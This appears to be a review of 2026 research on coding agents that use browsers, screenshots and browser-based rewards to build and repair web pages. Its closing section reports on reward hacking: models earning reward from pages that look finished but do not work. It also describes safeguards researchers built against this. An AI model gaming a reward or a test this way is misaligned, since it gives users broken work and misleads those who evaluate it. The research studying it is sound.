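Zhang and Li tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the animated pages of AnimWeb-Bench. Codex ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and received the video of the original page as a file. It scored lower on seven of the eight measures than GPT-5.6 Sol did when writing the page in one go.

A possible reason appears in Codex's logs. Codex often extracted frames from the video, tiled them into a contact sheet (for example, nine small pictures in one image), and worked from that. In the log that Zhang and Li print, it then submitted its first version without viewing it.

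Codex first received an instruction to open every frame at full size whenever it made a contact sheet. With that instruction still in place, it then got a tool that let it record its own page as a video, compare the recording with the original, and revise the code.

| Change | Appearance scores | Motion scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect single frames at full size | +7.3% to +22.0% | +11.6% to +15.6% |
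| Also record its own page | −0.3% to +2.5% | +4.0% to +7.0% |

These are relative gains, so a 10% rise takes a score from 0.30 to 0.33. Most of the improvement came from examining the original more closely. Seeing its own page helped Codex mainly with motion, where errors are hard to detect from the code.

With both changes, Codex beat GPT-6 Sol on all eight measures and Claude Fable 5.1 on six. Its motion was still far from the original. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.23 for velocity, and the largest gain from each change would raise that only to about 0.29.

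Zhang and Li wrote the frame instruction after studying Codex's behaviour on this same benchmark, so they present both changes as a way to locate the problem rather than as a finished method. The gains could be smaller on other benchmarks. The recording tool also gave Codex extra rounds of revision, which may account for some of the last 4% to 7%.

The recordings show only what moves as the page loads, so they would miss a fault in a drawer that opens on a click. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of research on code and images, argues more generally that browser feedback is incomplete unless it comes from testing how a page behaves in its different states.

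### The same system with and without sight

In *Coding with Eyes*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, though on desktop programs instead of web pages. Their benchmark asks a model to rebuild 984 Linux applications from screenshots and written instructions. A script then operates each rebuilt application, and the task counts as solved only if every step passes.

The VF-Coder system splits the work among three agents. A planner hands out the tasks, an operator uses the running program through screenshots, and a fixer edits the code. When the operator finds a fault, it stops and sends a report to the planner, which passes it to the fixer.

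Every system in this table used Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI are coding agents that debug from text, such as error messages.

| System | Solved | Would not start | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 21.7% | 25.2% | $0.01 |
| Gemini CLI | 24.8% | 7.1% | $0.13 |
| Cursor CLI | 25.5% | 1.6% | $0.17 |
| VF-Coder without the operator | 24.8% | 3.3% | $0.14 |
| VF-Coder, faults described in words | 27.6% | 5.3% | $0.20 |
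| VF-Coder, fixer also gets a screenshot | 28.3% | 4.5% | $0.21 |

Text was enough to get rid of most crashes. Without its operator, VF-Coder did about as well as the two text-based agents. The operator added 2.85 points, but it clicks as well as looks, so this gain combines the effects of sight and interaction. Sending the fixer a screenshot of the fault added only 0.65 points, or about six programs. Vision was therefore more useful for finding faults than for fixing them once the operator had described them.

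*LiveWorkspace* (2026) describes a harness that measures how the rendered page differs from a target design. It gives the coding agent a structured list of the differences, because with a screenshot the model has to work them out itself.

VF-Coder solves about 28 more of the 984 programs than Cursor CLI but costs 20% more, and more than 70% of the tasks remain unsolved. The paper's finer measures are less dependable than its success rates. Cursor CLI and the version of VF-Coder that describes faults in words have identical figures for colours (66.95%) and clicks (73.64%), which suggests a copying error.

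The harness affects the results here too. On 80 of the programs, the model Kimi K2.5 solved 13 alone, 15 in Kimi's own agent, and 20 in VF-Coder. Kimi's agent also debugs from screenshots.

### Agents that can look but seldom do

An agent that can view its own page may not do so. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bowerbird*, studied agents that build websites from designs. The model they planned to train viewed the rendered page after its last edit in only 10.6% of its runs.

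Skipping the final look at the page is risky because late edits often break things. When Qwen3.8-Max built full websites, 62.8% of its successful runs included an edit that broke something that had worked. Rewriting a whole file tended to help while the agent was first building the site, but once the site was running, 31.6% of such rewrites caused a passing check to fail.

Agents also neglect other useful habits unless their instructions mention them. Sun and colleagues looked at whether their model would review all the supplied images on one sheet and crop missing images out of the design. It did both in 4.8% of the runs where both would have helped, and in 63.9% when the instructions explained when to do each.

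*InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose at every step whether to ask the user a question, write code, check the page or submit it. It rewrites each of 101 website requests in four ways, to imitate users who leave out details, ramble, describe feelings instead of features, or contradict themselves. A simulated user has the full request but reveals only what the agent asks about.

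The coding agent writes a list of things to test on its page. A browser agent works through the list, stops at the first problem, and returns a screenshot, any error messages and an explanation.

The best of the nine models, Qwen3.6-Plus, met 38.8% of the requirements, weighted by difficulty. The models rarely asked questions, averaging 0.01 to 0.94 per task. They checked their pages more often, 0.35 to 1.51 times for every step of writing code, but the models that checked more did not clearly do better. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show how extra checking would affect any one of them.

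Wang and colleagues suggest that agents patched whatever the check reported without reconsidering whether they had understood the request. The check makes this likely, because the agent tests only what it put on its own list. If the user wants a cart that keeps its contents overnight but never mentions it, the agent won't list it, and no screenshot will show that it is missing. Qwen3.6-Plus met 53.7% of the requirements for users who rambled but only 26.5% for users who left out details.

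An agent can learn from a browser what its page does, but not what the user wanted. Written instructions can supply some of that missing information where a convention exists, as Google's guidance did for keyboard focus and forms.

### Working entirely by sight

*Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) appears to provide counter-evidence. Agents had to do programming work in the code editor VS Code as a person would, with screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The 300 tasks covered 15 kinds of work, from fixing reported issues to reproducing a web page. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 22.9%. When it could also edit files and run commands through two text tools, it reached 50.7%, slightly more than a specialised coding agent at 48.8%.

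The agents struggled to operate the crowded editor. Claude Sonnet 4 made at least one error in reading the screen or finding the right place on it in 95% of its runs. On short programming puzzles that need no vision, agents solved 25% when working by sight and 100% with the text tools.

The experiment shows only that typing code through a screen is a bad way to write it. The web tasks suggest that looking at the finished page is useful. When agents had both kinds of tool, they used the screen for 87.5% of their actions on Design2Code, often opening a live preview to compare their page with the target.

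Agents' average scores on those tasks also rose with each addition, from 23.5% by sight alone to 48.1% with the text tools, then to 79.5% when the researchers added ready-made shortcuts to the editor's functions, including the live preview. The shortcuts were added as a set, so the preview's own share of the gain is unknown.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best score by sight alone more than doubled over seven months of that period. The leading models now make few mistakes with the mouse in Office, so 22.9% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The text tools are still faster and cheaper for editing a file.

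### Training on repaired pages

Researchers can also use a browser to choose a model's training data. In HTMLCure, Wu and colleagues started with 97,000 requests for web pages. Only about 15% of the pages that Kimi K2.5 wrote in response were usable as they stood. Wu and colleagues tried to repair the rest, which researchers would usually discard.

Their software opens each page at several window sizes, operates its controls, and scores it out of 100. The score decides the kind of repair, a policy they checked against 592,830 repair attempts:

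| Score before repair | Policy | Average change from a targeted fix | Average change from a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Rewrite the page | +9.1 | +14.2 |
| 40 to 79 | Diagnose the fault, then repair | +11.3 | +8.3 |
| 80 or more | Leave it alone or refine slightly | −0.2 | −2.7 |

Of the rewrites of pages that were already good, 17% lowered the score by ten points or more, so an agent that keeps revising a working page can easily make it worse.

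The software tests every repaired page again, and it penalises repairs that gain in one area by losing in another:

adjusted score = new total − sum of (weight × points lost in each area)

Suppose a repair to a page that scores 70 adds 8 points for visual design but loses 4 for function, for a new total of 74. If the software then subtracted 1.5 times the loss in function, a weight chosen only for illustration, the adjusted score would be 68, and the software would keep the old page.

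Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 models of two sizes, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on equal numbers of pages from three sources. The table gives the percentage of HTMLBench's test cases passed and the average score on MiniAppBench, which a different team built:

| Training pages | 9B, HTMLBench | 9B, MiniAppBench | 27B, HTMLBench | 27B, MiniAppBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 37.8 | 53.7 | 41.2 | 62.5 |
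| Already good | 37.0 | 55.2 | 41.0 | 71.8 |
| Repaired | 40.9 | 55.1 | 43.7 | 75.1 |

At both model sizes, training on repaired pages gave the highest pass rate on HTMLBench. For the smaller model, however, the advantage over training on already good pages did not carry over to MiniAppBench. HTMLBench also uses the same scoring method as the software that chose the training pages, which probably favours the repaired set.

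### Making the browser confirm each repair

In WebWorld, Wu and colleagues require stricter proof. A vision model names a fault based on evidence from a page, and the software turns it into a contract with three parts: the result the repair must achieve, the actions that will test it, and the features that must keep working. For the cart drawer, the contract might be that clicking at the Remove button's position deletes the item, while the drawer still opens and the total still updates. The software rejects complaints such as "make it more polished" because no action can test them.

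Another model call edits the page, and the browser repeats the actions. If the repair works and nothing from earlier rounds has broken, the new page becomes the starting point for the next round and joins the training set.

Both halves of the test matter. Training on fully confirmed repairs raised the 9B model's pass rate on HTMLBench well above the 34.1% it reached after training on unrepaired pages. Training on repairs that had passed weaker checks, or none, left the model worse than training on unrepaired pages. Its pass rate was 31.9% when repairs did not have to preserve earlier features, and 31.0% when they did not have to be confirmed at all.

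Training the 27B model on confirmed repairs instead of unrepaired pages raised its HTMLBench pass rate from 33.5% to 43.2% and its MiniAppBench score from 70.6 to 85.5. This comparison makes the method look better than a comparison with the publicly available Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 76.5 on MiniAppBench without any of this training. The gain over that model is 9 points instead of 15. HTMLCure's best model scored 81.2, which is 15.3 points above its own baseline but less than 5 above the publicly available model.

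MiniAppBench is still better evidence for WebWorld than HTMLBench is, because six of HTMLCure's seven authors also worked on WebWorld. They did check that none of HTMLBench's prompts were in the training data.

Training on confirmed repairs did not make pages look better. The 27B model trained on them had a visual score of 8.9 out of 20, compared with 9.3 for the model trained on unrepaired pages. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no sequence of browser actions can confirm that a page is tasteful or gets the finer points of accessibility right.

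### Rewarding a model for passing tests

*InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the browser's results as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The researchers built the tests by recording every action, and its result, as a browser agent carried out 2,058 tasks on 275 real websites. A coding agent then built a clean copy of the relevant pages and wrote a script that repeats the actions. Other software repaired the copy or the script when the two did not match. The researchers kept the 1,736 pairs of copy and script that passed every test and looked at least 90% similar to the recording.

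Training had two stages. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, first learned to imitate the copied pages. It then wrote 32 versions of each page, and each version earned

reward = 0.5 × share of tests passed + 0.5 × visual similarity

To compare each reward with the others in its group, the training subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three versions earned 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50, the results would be about +1.2, 0 and −1.2. The training would then make the first version's code more likely and the third's less likely.

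| Training | IWR-Bench, actions completed | IWR-Bench, appearance | Vision2Web, function | Vision2Web, appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| Imitation only | 15.8 | 38.6 | 37.2 | 32.5 |
| Reward only | 31.5 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 29.2 |
| Both | 46.4 | 53.6 | 59.3 | 37.5 |

Imitation alone made pages look better but work worse. The reward improved function, and combining the two gave the best results on every measure. GPT-5.6 Luna is still far ahead on IWR-Bench, completing 80.0% of actions.

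Scripts also checked pages better than agents did. In a trial, a browser agent took 214 seconds per page and succeeded only 65.8% of the time, while the scripts took about 2 seconds.

### When a page satisfies the test but not the user

Any reward is a stand-in for what people want, so a model can raise it without helping them, which is called reward hacking. InterWebCoder's figures show how much reward a page can get without working. On 80 examples held back from training, the untrained model passed 0.75% of the test steps but scored 79% for visual similarity, which gives a reward of about 0.40 under the formula above.

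The pass rate is low partly because the scripts find each control by an identifier that users never see and that the untrained model usually left out. Xiao and colleagues therefore gave these identifiers double weight during imitation. Higher weights generally made the pages work less well. The model learned more than how to add identifiers, because it also improved on IWR-Bench and Vision2Web, where browser agents look for the controls themselves.

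Other teams build in safeguards:

- *ReLook* (2025) describes a training method in which a vision model scores the page, and a page that produces no valid screenshot earns nothing.
- *WebUIProof* (2026) adds small bonuses for code with realistic structure and behaviour, to discourage minimal pages that only look finished.
- Sun and colleagues use a model to estimate progress while a site cannot yet run, then replace the last estimate with the measured score, so that code the model overrates earns no lasting credit.

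These precautions show that researchers expect reward hacking, but not how often it happens. The closest thing to a measurement is WebWorld's experiment with a vision model as the only judge of repairs. The experiment raised the trained model's total score on HTMLBench but not its pass rate on the test cases.
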